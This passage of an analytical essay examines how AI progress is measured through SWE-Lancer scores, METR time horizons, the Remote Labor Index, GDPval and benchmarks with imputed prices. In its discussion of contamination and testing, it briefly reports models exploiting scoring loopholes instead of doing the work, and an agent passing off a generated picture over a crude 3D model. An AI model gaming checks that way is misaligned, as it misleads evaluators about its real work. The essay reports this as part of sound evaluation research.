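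GPT-5.1 scored 69.7% on SWE-Lancer, and GPT-5.3-Codex scored 81.4%. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.1 for developers* (2025) dates GPT-5.1's release to developers to November 13, 2025, 84 days before GPT-5.3-Codex's release. The odds of success rose from 2.30 to 4.38, a factor of 1.90, which has a natural logarithm of 0.64. Dividing by 0.6 gives 1.07 doublings of the time horizon in 84 days, or one every 78 days.

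That is faster than METR's trend. Starting from 69.7%, a four-month doubling would have brought the score to about 78%, and a seven-month doubling to about 75%. But with only 197 tasks, the difference could easily be chance. If we treat the two scores as results from independent samples of tasks, the 95% range for the doubling time runs from about 45 to 290 days, which includes both of METR's figures. (Both models did the same tasks, which reduces the noise somewhat, but OpenAI didn't publish the task-by-task results needed to calculate by how much.)

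The choice of starting model makes an even bigger difference:

| Compared with GPT-5.3-Codex | Days between them | Gain in log-odds | Implied doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1, high effort | 84 | 0.64 | 78 days |
| GPT-5.2, extra high effort | 56 | 0.40 | 84 days |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, extra high effort | 78 | 0.10 | About 16 months |

GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 79.9% in November 2025, higher than GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.2-Codex scored later. Measured from that model, progress on SWE-Lancer appears to have nearly stopped. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max is arguably the better baseline for GPT-5.3-Codex, since both are coding models and OpenAI ran both at extra high effort. However, The Decoder labels the November benchmark "SWE-Lancer IC SWE", without "Diamond", so the tasks may have been different.

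Reasoning effort could account for much of the gain from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.3-Codex. In November, OpenAI compared GPT-5.1-Codex at high effort with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max at extra high effort, and the gap was 0.70 in log-odds, more than that entire gain. Some of the gap came from a better model and some from longer reasoning, but the scores don't separate the two.

The slope of 0.6 is another weak point because it comes from METR's tasks. Nobody has measured the slope for SWE-Lancer, which would require knowing how long the jobs take people. If SWE-Lancer's slope were 0.9, the gain since GPT-5.1 would be 0.71 doublings, or one every 118 days, almost exactly METR's doubling time of four months. A rapid rise in scores could therefore result from either fast progress or a steep slope.

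The formula also assumes that every task has the same length, but SWE-Lancer's tasks vary. Suppose that half of the jobs take one hour, the other half take 16, and a model has a horizon of four hours. With a slope of 0.6, it succeeds on 77% of the short jobs and 23% of the long ones, or 50% overall. If the horizon doubles, those rates rise to 86% and 35%, and the overall score rises to 61%. The log-odds of the overall score rise by 0.43 instead of 0.60. Mixed lengths therefore make progress look slower than it is, so on this count the 1.07 doublings since GPT-5.1 are, if anything, an underestimate.

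### Two comparisons with measured horizons

o3 and GPT-5 have both dollar scores and time horizons, and OpenAI ran both models at high effort for the same announcement. GPT-5's horizon is 0.57 doublings longer, which should add 0.34 to the log-odds of success. o3 earned $86,000. If the total available was still $236,000 and price had no effect on success, the formula predicts that GPT-5 would earn about $106,000. It earned $112,000, so the two measures roughly agree on the improvement from o3 to GPT-5.

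GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored higher on SWE-Lancer than its time horizon predicts. GPT-5 had earned $112,000, which was 47% of the original total, or about 57% if OpenAI had already dropped the 40 tasks and those tasks had average prices. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's horizon was only 18% longer than GPT-5's, so the formula predicts a score between 51% and 61%, but the reported score was 79.9%. Even with a horizon of 350 minutes, the top of METR's range, the predicted score would be at most 75%.

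Between the two scores, OpenAI switched from dollars to percentages, raised the reasoning effort, and may have changed the tasks, so the increase is not good evidence of a sudden jump in the value of work that AI can do. If GPT-5 was better at cheap jobs than expensive ones, its success rate was higher than its dollar share, and part of the increase comes from the change of unit. A success rate for GPT-5 or a dollar total for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max would show how large that part is.

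Over the whole period, SWE-Lancer scores rose faster than METR's trend would suggest. From GPT-4o's 8.0% to GPT-5.3-Codex's 81.4%, the log-odds increased by 3.92, which equals 6.5 doublings of the time horizon at a slope of 0.6 log-odds per doubling. Counting from GPT-4o's release in May 2024, that is one doubling every 97 days. A slope of about 0.75, well within the plausible range, would give a doubling time of four months.

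*General capability* (Lewis, 2026) argues that claims about the speed of AI progress need a scale on which one unit always represents the same amount of improvement, and that no such scale exists. This is a deeper objection to all of these conversions, including log-odds. The formula assumes that each doubling is an equal step, but Nguyen and Fithian found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are about equally hard for AI, so the assumption fails for short tasks. The models from 2025 onward have 50% horizons well above that range, so the problem mostly affects comparisons that start with GPT-4o or earlier.

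### Old fixes and faulty tests

The most obvious threat to SWE-Lancer scores is contamination, meaning that the answers were in a model's training data. Every job is older than the benchmark, and Expensify's accepted fixes are public. The way OpenAI built some of the tasks may make this worse. If the Hacker News commenter was right that OpenAI inserted many of the bugs into later versions of the code, a model that had memorized the later code could find an inserted bug by looking for the line that differs, even if it hadn't memorized the fix.

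If every model had trained on the fixes to the same extent, their scores would be too high, but the improvement from one model to the next might still be real. The greater concern is that newer models may have trained on more of the fixes or memorized them better, which would make contamination look like progress. One test would be to build new tasks from jobs that Expensify posted after a model's training data ends and see whether the model's score drops.

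OpenAI's results on other benchmarks provide some indirect evidence about whether familiarity with public fixes helps models on SWE-Lancer. OpenAI describes SWE-Bench Pro, a set of software engineering problems in four programming languages, as more resistant to contamination than the older SWE-bench Verified. GPT-5.2 scored 55.6% on SWE-Bench Pro and GPT-5.3-Codex 56.8%, a gain of 0.05 in log-odds, while the two models differ by 0.40 on SWE-Lancer. We would expect this contrast if familiarity with public fixes were helping. But on Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests command-line work, scores rose from 62.2% to 77.3%, a gain of 0.73. The gain from a new model evidently varies a lot between benchmarks, so I would not put much weight on the contrast with SWE-Bench Pro alone.

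Faulty tests can raise scores through loopholes like the one Zhu and colleagues found, or lower them by rejecting correct work. Rejecting correct work matters more as scores approach the maximum. If 5% of the tasks were impossible to pass, GPT-5.3-Codex would have solved 86% of the rest and GPT-5.1 73%. The gain in log-odds between them would then be 0.78 instead of 0.64, and the implied doubling time would fall from 78 days to 65.

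Who does the testing also matters. OpenAI ran SWE-Lancer on models it was about to sell, and its announcements don't describe any check for cheating. METR makes six attempts per task with each model, searches them for cases where the model exploited the scoring instead of doing the work, and has several people review the suspicious ones. Some of its tasks are private, which limits contamination. But METR isn't completely independent. It evaluated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve what METR published.

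### Long tasks that nobody timed

Time horizons also have problems, mainly with the longest tasks. Of the 228 tasks in METR's suite, 31 take eight hours or more, and METR has human timings for only five of those and estimates for the other 26. A model's horizon depends most on tasks near the length where it starts to fail, so measured horizons depend more on these estimates as models improve.

The resulting estimates have very wide ranges. For Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. In May, METR published an early result for Claude Mythos Preview and added its warning about measurements above 16 hours. A model with a 20-hour horizon and one with a 40-hour horizon might do equally well on METR's suite.

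Guessed task lengths had little effect on METR's time horizons in early 2026. When METR capped task lengths at eight hours, the 50% horizons fell by only 10 to 15%. The human timings are a larger source of error because METR averages only the successful attempts, so a task that most people failed can still look short. ErnestScribbler found that accounting for failed attempts raises horizons by 28 to 47%.

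Errors like these mostly shift all the horizons together without changing the doubling time. ErnestScribbler describes a possible exception. If METR tended to give harder tasks to stronger people, the times for those tasks would be too short compared with the times for easy ones, and horizons would seem to grow more slowly than they did. Checking this would require data on who attempted which task.

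It is also unclear whether either record carries over to ordinary work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons based on METR's with internal data from OpenAI and Google on how long a task AI could handle there. At an 80% success rate, the METR-based figures were 33 times OpenAI's and 41 times Google's for matching models. For the strongest models of September 2026, Naam's METR-based figure is 26.7 hours, 133 times OpenAI's central estimate, which is therefore about 12 minutes.

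Naam derived those METR-based figures from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number, rather than from METR's own measurements, so any error in the conversion affects the ratio. The companies' tasks differ from METR's in length, but they are also messier and often have no automatic test. Still, a gap a tenth as large as Naam's 133 would be far bigger than any of the errors in METR's timings. OpenAI built SWE-Lancer by turning real jobs into self-contained tasks with automatic tests, so a high score there is open to the same doubt.

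## The Remote Labor Index

The Remote Labor Index draws on hundreds of freelancers in many trades and has people judge the work, whereas SWE-Lancer's jobs all came from one company and a program decides whether a model has completed them. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit research group, and Scale AI, which sells training data and evaluations to AI developers, released the index in October 2025. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) describes 240 projects worth $143,991 in total. The median project cost $200 and took a professional 11.5 hours, while the averages were $633 and 28.9 hours.

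The benchmark's main score is the automation rate, the share of projects where the judges find the AI's work at least as good as the professional's.

### Where the projects and prices came from

The researchers advertised on Upwork in more than 40 categories of work and bought projects that freelancers had already completed. The 358 freelancers had completed an average of 89 Upwork jobs each, and they sold their projects for $15 to $200 apiece. The researchers kept 207 of these projects and got most of the benchmark's other projects from people whose digital work they had found online. Each project consists of a brief, any files needed for the job, and the finished work, which sets the standard the AI has to meet. The freelancers chose which projects to sell, so they probably left out their worst work.

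The professionals also supplied the prices, reporting either what they had earned for the project or what they thought would be a fair price for redoing it from scratch. The $143,991 therefore mixes payouts and estimates, although Mazeika and colleagues say that clients paid for most of the projects. About 5% of the projects have no price and 16% have no completion time.

The money is spread very unevenly across the projects. The most expensive one cost $22,500, nearly 16% of the total. The median is $200, so the cheaper half of the projects can't be worth more than about $23,000 together. The most expensive project is therefore worth about as much as the cheapest 114. By the measure used earlier for SWE-Lancer, the benchmark's effective number of jobs is at most 36, even if all the other projects had the same price.

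Unlike Expensify, these freelancers reported hours as well as prices. On logarithmic scales, the correlation between the two is 0.785, so differences in hours account for about 62% of the variation in price (0.785² ≈ 0.62). Prices could add at most the remaining 38% to the information in the hours, and some of that 38% is rounding and memory error. The true correlation could also be weaker, because freelancers who remembered only the price or only the hours may have calculated the other from their usual hourly rate.

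### How much of it is software

Little of the benchmark is software. Judges had to be able to view everything in a web browser, so the researchers excluded back-end development and desktop and mobile apps. They also excluded software testing. Of Upwork's 12 categories under web, mobile and software development, only three are in the final set: web development, web and mobile design, and game development. The set includes none of Upwork's five IT and networking categories, but it does include data analysis and data extraction, which can both involve programming.

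The seven largest categories in the Remote Labor Index include game development, video, 3D modeling, graphic design, audio and architecture. Most of these are not software work, so a model could complete every software project in the set and still have a low automation rate.

Even the software projects usually require more than code. One brief asks for a web game in which identical objects merge when they collide. The game has to run on phones and computers and stay under 5 MB, and it needs relaxing background music and a satisfying sound when objects merge. Some early agents produced web games that worked but looked unprofessional, and the judges rejected them. An end-to-end test like SWE-Lancer's would probably have passed some of those games. Another brief, closer to pure programming, asks for an interactive dashboard of world happiness scores, with a map linked to a second chart. Claude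 Sonnet 4.5 succeeded on a similar project, a web visualization that needed only code.

Mazeika and colleagues argue that this mix is closer to real freelance work than earlier benchmarks are. To compare them, they had a language model sort the benchmark's briefs and Upwork's category names into software, research and writing, and everything else. Each Upwork category counts once, however many jobs it has. They acknowledge that counting jobs instead would give software a larger share, so the benchmark probably has less software than the market does.

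The Remote Labor Index also leaves out content writing because AI could already do many of those projects. That makes sense for a benchmark meant to track progress, but it means the automation rate is not an estimate of how much freelance work AI can do. An estimate that included writing jobs would presumably have been higher from the start.

### How the judges decide

A judge reads the brief, looks through the professional's work and the AI's, and rates the AI's work as worse than a reasonable client would accept, as good as the professional's, or better. The last two ratings count as success. Three judges rate each project, and the majority decides. If the professional's own work has small flaws, the judges are supposed to forgive the same flaws in the AI's.

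Each judgment took 11.4 minutes on average, with a soft limit of 20 minutes. This is quick for work that took a professional 11.5 hours, but the early failures were easy to spot. One agent delivered an 8-second video when the client had asked for an 8-minute one. Across the agents tested at launch, 18% of deliverables had corrupted or unusable files, 36% were incomplete and 46% were of poor quality. Some had more than one of these problems.

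The judges agreed 94.4% of the time, but nearly every project failed, and two judges who each passed 3% of the projects at random would agree 94.2% of the time. The researchers' checks are better evidence. They re-examined every success and removed the mistaken ones, then re-judged 50 randomly chosen comparisons and found no work that the judges had wrongly rejected. With a sample of 50, the true error rate could still be as high as 5.8%, more than twice the best automation rate at launch.

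### What the first agents earned

The first results are close to zero on every measure. The number of completed projects in the table is the automation rate multiplied by the 240 projects, so a rate of 2.5% gives 6.

| Agent, October 2025 | Projects completed | Automation rate | Dollars earned | Dollar share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manus | 6 | 2.5% | $1,720 | 1.2% |
| Grok 4 | 5 | 2.1% | $858 | 0.6% |
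| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5 | 2.1% | $1,280 | 0.9% |
| GPT-5, command line | 4 | 1.7% | $1,180 | 0.8% |
| ChatGPT agent | 3 | 1.3% | $520 | 0.4% |
| GPT-5, computer use | 2 | 0.8% | $858 | 0.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2 | 0.8% | $210 | 0.1% |

GPT-5 appears twice because the researchers tried it in two scaffolds, one where it typed commands and one where it used a screen and mouse.

Ranking the models by dollars earned instead of projects completed changes their order. Grok 4 and Sonnet 4.5 each completed five projects, but Sonnet's were worth $422 more. GPT-5 earned more than Grok 4 from four projects. With the screen and mouse, GPT-5 completed only two projects but matched Grok 4's total to the dollar, which may be a coincidence or a copying error. If it is an error and Grok 4's total is the wrong one, the comparisons with Grok 4 don't hold.

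These differences are weak evidence about how the agents compare. One more success on a $500 project would have put Grok 4 ahead of both Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. Even the automation rates are rough, since six successes in 240 attempts are compatible with a true rate of about 1% to 5%.

Every agent's dollar share is lower than its automation rate, often by half or more. We would expect a gap like this even if agents were equally likely to succeed at cheap and expensive projects, because most of the money is in a few expensive ones, and an agent with six successes will usually miss all of them. If prices follow a log-normal curve (one where the logarithms of the prices form a bell curve) with this median and average, six projects picked at random would typically be worth about $2,600 in total, compared with $3,800 for six average-priced projects. Manus's $1,720 is on the low side, but well within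 the range expected from chance. The agents also probably succeeded on some of the same projects, so the seven rows are not independent evidence.

Agents succeeded mostly in audio, images, report writing and data visualization. They separated vocals from accompaniment, made sound effects for a retro video game, and designed logos and advertisements.

Because the agents had so few successes, Mazeika and colleagues also compared their work with one another's, asking which of two attempts was closer to completion. They turned the answers into an Elo score, a rating system from chess in which a 400-point lead means 10-to-1 odds of winning. The professionals' work is fixed at 1,000. Manus scored 509 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 411, and newer models generally did better than older ones. Unlike the automation rate and the dollar total, this score reflects progress on projects that no agent can finish.

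### Autoflation

Autoflation includes the cost of running the AI, which dollars earned leave out. The idea is to take the fixed set of projects, have each one done by the cheapest method that produces acceptable work, and see how far the total bill falls:

autoflation = 1 − Σ min(H, A) / Σ H

For each project, H is the professional's price and A is the lowest cost at which any tested AI agent completed it. If no agent did, A is infinite and the professional gets the job.

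Three projects might cost $100, $500 and $2,000 when people do them. An AI might complete the first for $20 and the second for $600, but fail on the third.

| Professional's price | AI's cost | Cheapest acceptable method |
|---|---|---|
| $100 | $20 | $20 |
| $500 | $600 | $500 |
| $2,000 | Failed | $2,000 |
| **$2,600** | | **$2,520** |

The AI's success rate is 67% and its dollar share is $600 out of $2,600, or 23%. But the bill falls only from $2,600 to $2,520, so autoflation is 3%. Most of the dollar share comes from the $500 project, where using the AI would cost more than hiring a person.

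Scale AI's leaderboard reports "cost savings", which sounds similar to autoflation but can differ greatly from it. Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* defines it as the percentage saved on each project, averaged over all projects. In the example, the AI saves 80% on the first project and nothing on the third. If the client hires a person for the second, the average is 27%, about nine times the autoflation, because the average gives a $100 job the same weight as a $2,000 job. Autoflation is the better guide to a client's total spending.

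Autoflation also depends on all the agents tested, since the client can pick the cheapest one for each project. Testing another agent can raise it but never lower it. A price cut by an AI company can also raise it, even if the models become no more capable.

At launch, the average attempt by an agent cost $2.34, too little to matter much in the formula. But the formula counts only the cost of successful attempts, and a real client doesn't know in advance which projects the AI can do. At that average, trying Manus on all 240 projects would have cost about $560. Subtracting this from the $1,720 of work completed leaves a saving of about $1,160, or 0.8% of the bill.

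Checking all the projects would also have taken one person about 46 hours, at 11.4 minutes each, and paying that person more than about $25 an hour would have eliminated the saving. A client without a finished professional version to compare against might well need longer.

### From 2.5% to 41.3%

By early 2026 the best automation rate had risen only to 4.17%, or 10 projects, for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. It then roughly doubled twice, to 8.3% for Opus 4.8 and 15.8% for Fable 5, another Anthropic model. *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, a 2026 update from the Center for AI Safety, gives these two figures and 6.3% for GPT-5.5.

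Many accounts, including the newsletter Import AI (2026) in early July, give Fable 5's success rate as 16.1%. This was the Center's first figure, from an incomplete run, and corresponds to 35 successes in 218 projects. The US government had restricted access to the model before the Center had results for the other 22 of the 240 projects, as The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* explains. If Fable 5 had failed all 22, its rate would have been 14.6%, still the highest at the time. The missing projects were spread evenly across fields and levels of difficulty, according to *AI打工大排行* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology outlet 新智元. The later figure of 15.8% fits 38 successes in 240, so presumably the Center finished the run after the government lifted its restrictions, and Fable 5 completed three of the 22.

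Part of the increase since launch comes from a better setup for the AI agents. The launch agents had a budget of at most $30 per project, and those using Scale AI's computer-use scaffold had a default limit of one hour. In 2026 each model had up to 24 hours and a Linux computer with more than 30 professional programs for work such as 3D modeling and video editing, plus a powerful graphics processor when a project needed one. The Center ran the models in Claude Code and Codex CLI, which programmers already use with them, and added the ability to operate a screen and mouse. A second AI agent reviewed each piece of work as a demanding client would, and the first agent revised it until the reviewer approved it or the budget ran out.

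The Center's update doesn't include an older model tested under the new conditions, so the effect of these improvements can't be cleanly separated from that of better models. A scaffold can matter a great deal. At launch, GPT-5 completed four projects with one scaffold and two with the other. But Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 had the same scaffold and time limit, and 38 successes against 20 is too large a gap to be luck, so most of the difference is probably due to the model.

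The two models had different budgets. The Center capped spending at $50 per project, but at $150 for Fable 5, which charged more per token (the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes). These caps are large compared with the median project price of $200. If Fable 5 spent its full $150, the client would save $50 on a $200 project but pay $50 more than a person would charge on a $100 project. The automation rate counts both as complete successes.

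Trying Fable 5 on every project could have cost more than it saved. At $150 each, 240 attempts would cost $36,000, a quarter of what the professionals charged. If Fable 5's share of the total dollar value equaled its automation rate, it would have completed about $22,800 of work and broken even at about $95 per attempt, not counting the cost of checking the results. Under the same assumption, Opus 4.8 would have completed about $12,000 of work, almost exactly the cost of 240 attempts at $50 each.

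Actual spending was lower, since the Center chose caps that most projects wouldn't reach. A client could also save money by trying AI only on projects that looked promising. But AI costs had been small enough to ignore at $2.34 per attempt, and they no longer were, and an automation rate six times as high did not mean that autoflation was six times as high.

In November 2026, Fable 5.2 reached 41.3%, compared with about 21.3% for Opus 5.5 and 20.8% for GPT-6 Astra (Hinchcliffe, *The Looming Labor Cliff*, 2026). These rates correspond to 99, 51 and 50 of the 240 projects. *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a review of the model, singles out its gain on this benchmark as large and important, while some of its other scores barely differed from those of Opus 5.5. Fable 5.2 is also cheaper to run than the version before it. At the listed price of $40 per million output tokens (Anthropic,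 *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*, 2026), $150 would pay for 3.75 million output tokens, ignoring the cost of input.

The best score therefore doubled about every three months over the benchmark's first year. Hinchcliffe warns against extrapolating this pace because the score cannot exceed 100%. The best score is already 41.3%, so it can double only once more.

### An automated judge that was too generous

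Human judging is slow and expensive, so the Center tried to replace it with an AI agent that opens both versions of a project and decides whether a client would accept the AI's. The Center adjusted the agent's strictness so that it passed about as much of four earlier models' work as human judges had (3.3%), then tried it on two newer models.

| Model | Human judges | Automated judge | Overstatement |
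|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% (15 projects) | 17.9% (43 projects) | 2.9 times |
| Opus 4.8 | 8.33% (20 projects) | 18.8% (45 projects) | 2.3 times |

The automated judge ranked models in nearly the same order as people did, but it overstated their scores by factors that varied between models, so dividing by a constant wouldn't correct them. It also gave the two new models almost equal scores, although people had passed a third more of Opus 4.8's work than of the other model's.

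One of GPT-5.5's projects shows how an AI judge can misgrade work. The client wanted a floor plan and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 delivered a good-looking picture, but it made the picture with an image generator, and its 3D model was crude and misshapen. To notice this, a judge has to open the 3D file in the right program and look around, which is the kind of computer use that AI agents are worst at. The Center for AI Safety concludes that an AI judge has the same weaknesses as the AI workers it grades.

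The new scaffold may have made faults harder for the automated judge to catch. An AI reviewer had already sent the work back for changes until it approved the result, so the remaining faults were more likely to be ones an AI would miss. Running the automated judge on work the same models produced without a reviewer would show how much this matters.

### Why the Center could not fit a time horizon

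The benchmark has human completion times for most of its projects, so the Center tried to calculate time horizons from them. It grouped the projects by completion time and measured each model's success rate in each group. Success rates stayed flat or rose slightly as the projects got longer, when they should have fallen, so the Center decided not to report any horizons.

METR's formula shows why a flat line is fatal. Rearranged, it gives the horizon h as

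log₂ h = log₂ t + L/β

where L is the log-odds of success on a task of length t and β is again the slope. Opus 4.8 succeeded on 8.3% of projects, so L is about −2.4. Suppose that this was its success rate on projects of the median length, 11.5 hours. With METR's usual slope of 0.6, its horizon would be 43 minutes. With a slope of 0.25, it would be 54 seconds, and with 0.1 it would be less than three thousandths of a second. As the slope approaches zero, the result depends almost entirely on tiny errors in measuring it.

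The Center explains that task length predicts difficulty for AI within some fields, including coding, but not across all remote work. AI still can't do some tasks that a professional does quickly, such as transcribing music or playtesting a real-time game. Other work, including some digital art and coding, would take a person hours, but models finish it in minutes. The Center adds that the pattern may change as models improve.

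At launch, when the best agent had six successes, there could well have been too few to reveal a slope, but that explanation works less well for Fable 5. About 200 projects have completion times, or roughly 50 in each quarter when sorted by length. If Fable 5's success rate had fallen with length as steeply as it does on METR's tasks, it should have completed about 18 of the 50 shortest projects and only one or two of the 50 longest. Chance could hide a gentle slope in data like this, but not one as steep as METR's.

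Errors in the completion times would flatten the line too. METR timed most of its tasks, whereas these freelancers reported their own hours, often as round numbers. If half of the variation in the reported times (on a log scale) were error, a true slope of 0.6 would appear as about 0.3. Fable 5 should then have completed about 13 of the shortest 50 and 4 of the longest 50. The difference would still be clear, so timing errors are probably not the whole explanation either.

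The mix of trades could hide even a steep slope. Imagine two trades, one hard for AI and one easier, in which quadrupling a project's length halves the success rate:

| | Short projects | Long projects |
|---|---|---|
| Harder trade | 8 of 80 (10%) | 1 of 20 (5%) |
| Easier trade | 10 of 20 (50%) | 20 of 80 (25%) |
| Both together | 18 of 100 (18%) | 21 of 100 (21%) |

Longer projects are harder within each trade, but the overall success rate rises with length because more of the long projects are in the easier trade. The Center's examples fit this pattern, since music transcription is quick but difficult while digital art is slow but easy.

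To test this, the Center could fit a single slope while letting each trade have its own overall difficulty. Fitting each trade separately wouldn't work yet, because Fable 5's 38 successes average fewer than two for each of the benchmark's 23 categories. Fable 5.2's 99 successes would make the single-slope test much more informative.

If trades differ this much, the flat line is evidence against applying a software horizon to other work, but not against time horizons for software. Opus 4.6 has a horizon of about 12 hours on METR's tasks, but it completed only 4% of the Remote Labor Index, where the median project takes 11.5 hours.

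The flat line also limits what scoring in dollars can add here. Price rises with hours on this benchmark, so if success doesn't depend on hours, it probably doesn't depend much on price. A model's dollar share should then be close to its automation rate on average, but much noisier. For a model at 15.8%, chance alone produces a typical error of about 2.4 percentage points in the automation rate and at least 6 points in the dollar share. The result on the $22,500 project alone would move the dollar share by nearly 16 points, about as much as Fable 5 might be expected to earn from all the other projects combined.

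## Benchmarks that estimate what a task is worth

Few clients publish what they paid for a job along with the files needed to redo it. Most benchmarks that report dollars therefore use imputed prices, which are researchers' estimates rather than amounts clients paid. Researchers can base these estimates on the budgets in job listings, on the hours a task should take multiplied by a wage, or on experts' opinions of what the work would cost. The method matters because some of these prices add no information beyond the estimated hours.

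### Programming tests made from job listings

*Can AI Freelancers Compete?*, from May 2025, started with about 9,200 data analysis and software listings on Freelancer.com, a site where clients post jobs and freelancers bid for them. Each listing gives the client's budget range, not the amount eventually paid. The researchers took the middle of each range, converted it to dollars, and trained a statistical model to predict it from the job's five main skill tags, such as "excel" or "machine learning". The tags explained about 65% of the variation in price among listings the model hadn't seen.

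The model's prediction, which averaged $306, then became the task's price. Two jobs with the same tags would usually get the same price, even if one took a day and the other a month.

The researchers used partly automated rules to turn each listing into a self-contained problem with a single objective and about four automatic tests. They compare the problems in difficulty to easy or medium ones on LeetCode, a site for practicing coding puzzles. Each AI model got one attempt per task, without tools, and earned the full price if its answer passed every test.

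| Model | Tasks solved | Success rate | Earned | Average price of solved tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 877 | 78.7% | $1,521,617 | $1,735 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 862 | 77.3% | $1,491,372 | $1,730 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 764 | 68.5% | $1,327,080 | $1,737 |
| Mistral 7B | 474 | 42.5% | $702,372 | $1,482 |

These were small models even in early 2025, so the scores are now only of historical interest. The dollar figures are also inconsistent. At an average of $306, the 1,115 tasks would be worth about $341,000 in total, but the reported total is $1.6 million, and Claude 3.5 Haiku alone earned nearly that much. This may be because the earnings add up the original budgets instead of the predicted prices, but that is a guess.

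Even a total of $1.6 million looks too low. It would mean that the 238 tasks Haiku failed were worth only $329 each on average, compared with $1,735 for the tasks it solved. The average for solved tasks is almost identical for the top three models, although their success rates range from 68.5% to 78.7%. We would expect this if price had little to do with success and the average task was worth about $1,700, which would put the total near $1.9 million. Haiku's dollar share would then be about 79%, the same as its success rate, rather than the 95% that the researchers report.

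A more basic problem than the incorrect totals is that the rewritten tasks are no longer the jobs that clients had budgeted for. The example in the paper's appendix began as a listing for a permanent job at a Big Four consulting firm, for a specialist in Celonis, a program for analyzing business processes. The budget was €20,000 to €50,000, presumably the annual salary. The benchmark's version is a 60-minute quiz with four multiple-choice questions and four short text-processing problems, such as counting the approved purchase orders in a list. A model that passes has shown some knowledge of SQL and Python, but its answers aren't worth $38,290, the midpoint of the budget in dollars.

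SWE-Lancer has a milder form of this problem if, as one reader found, some of its inserted bugs are simpler than the originals, but the model still has to repair the client's app. For benchmarks that estimate what a task is worth, I would treat the success rates as results on a set of coding exercises and ignore the earnings.

### Hours multiplied by a wage

A more common method is to estimate how many hours a professional would need and multiply by their hourly pay. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) did this in *$OneMillion-Bench* for 400 tasks in finance, law, healthcare, natural science and industry. Two or three senior experts estimated the hours for each task, and the wages came from government statistics and industry reports. If a source gave only wages, the researchers added 30% for benefits and other employment costs.

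Half the tasks are set in China, and the other 200 are worth $1,008,370 in total. Across fields, the average hours per task in those 200 differ by up to 40%, while the average wage differs by a factor of about four. The average healthcare task takes 22.9 hours at $355 an hour, for an imputed price of $8,189. The average natural science task takes 22.4 hours at $85 an hour, for an imputed price of $1,907. A model that completed all the healthcare tasks and no others would have a dollar share of 32%, compared with 8% for one that completed only the natural science tasks, although each group accounts for about 18% of the hours.

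Yang and colleagues included a task in this benchmark only if several leading AI agents failed it. Low scores are partly a result of that selection, so the benchmark's dollar share doesn't estimate how much professional work AI can do.

The estimated hours may also be too high. They average about 25 per task, but the experts spent a little over 2,000 hours creating all 400 tasks, or about five hours each. That included writing a reference answer and having a second expert review it. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because people who write a question about something they know well can answer it faster than someone starting fresh. Still, a fivefold gap is large enough that I would want to see timed attempts.

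Estimates of software work can be just as uncertain. For *AlphaEval* (2026), which tests agents on tasks from real companies, an AI system estimated the hours and human experts then corrected them. The experts cut the software engineering total from 2,458 hours to 946 because code from one task could be reused in another. At a fixed salary, that lowers the work's estimated value by more than 60%. In healthcare, the experts raised the total from 86 hours to 132.

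*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's benchmark of professional work, covers far more occupations. Professionals in 44 occupations wrote its 1,320 tasks based on their own work, and 220 of the tasks are public. The writers estimated how long each task would take, and others in the same occupation checked the estimates. A task's price is its average estimated time multiplied by the median US hourly wage for the occupation. In the public set, the median task takes five hours and is worth about $175. Patwardhan and colleagues note that these prices are probably too low for these professionals, who had 14 years of experience on average and would earn more than the median.

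GDPval's main score is the percentage of comparisons with a professional's work that the AI wins or ties, not a dollar amount. Experts judge each pair without being told which work is the AI's. The best model at launch, Claude Opus 4.1, scored 47.6%. GPT-5.2 Pro had reached 74% by February 2026, according to *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026), a review for the research group Epoch AI. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026), a later study of how much economic value AI produces per unit of energy, converts such results into money by assigning a dollar value to each AI output that wins or ties.

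Imputed prices do have a use here, which is to compare the cost of a person with the cost of using AI. On the public tasks, an expert's work cost $361 on average, and an expert needed 109 minutes, worth $86, to check an AI's attempt. GPT-5 won 39% of comparisons outright. Suppose that an employer tries GPT-5 once on every task and has an expert redo the 61% that it doesn't win. The average cost is then

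$86 + 0.61 × $361 + about $1 for the model ≈ $307

which is a saving of 15%. A dollar share of 39% would suggest a much larger one. The calculation is hard on the AI in one respect, since experts who looked again at GPT-5's losing work most often called it acceptable but worse than the human's.

### What the wage adds to the hours

In the earlier example with ten jobs, the dollar share would have equaled the share of hours if every job had paid the same hourly rate. To see why, let t be a task's human completion time and r its hourly pay, with s again 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. Each price is r·t, so

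dollar share = Σ(r·t·s) / Σ(r·t)

If r is the same for every task, it cancels:

dollar share = Σ(t·s) / Σt

This is the share of hours, or the success rate with each task weighted by its hours. Doubling the wage changes nothing except the total printed on the benchmark. When hourly pay does vary, the two shares are related by

dollar share = share of hours × (average hourly pay for the completed work / average hourly pay for all the work)

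where both averages are total pay divided by total hours. Everything that dollars add is in the second factor.

Suppose three software tasks take 20 hours in total. In one version, every programmer earns $60 an hour. In the other, routine work pays $25 an hour, ordinary programming $60 and security work $200.

| Task | Hours | Price at one wage | Price at three wages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move a shop's product data to a new site | 12 | $720 | $300 |
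| Add a booking form | 5 | $300 | $300 |
| Close a security hole in a payment page | 3 | $180 | $600 |
| **Total** | **20** | **$1,200** | **$1,200** |

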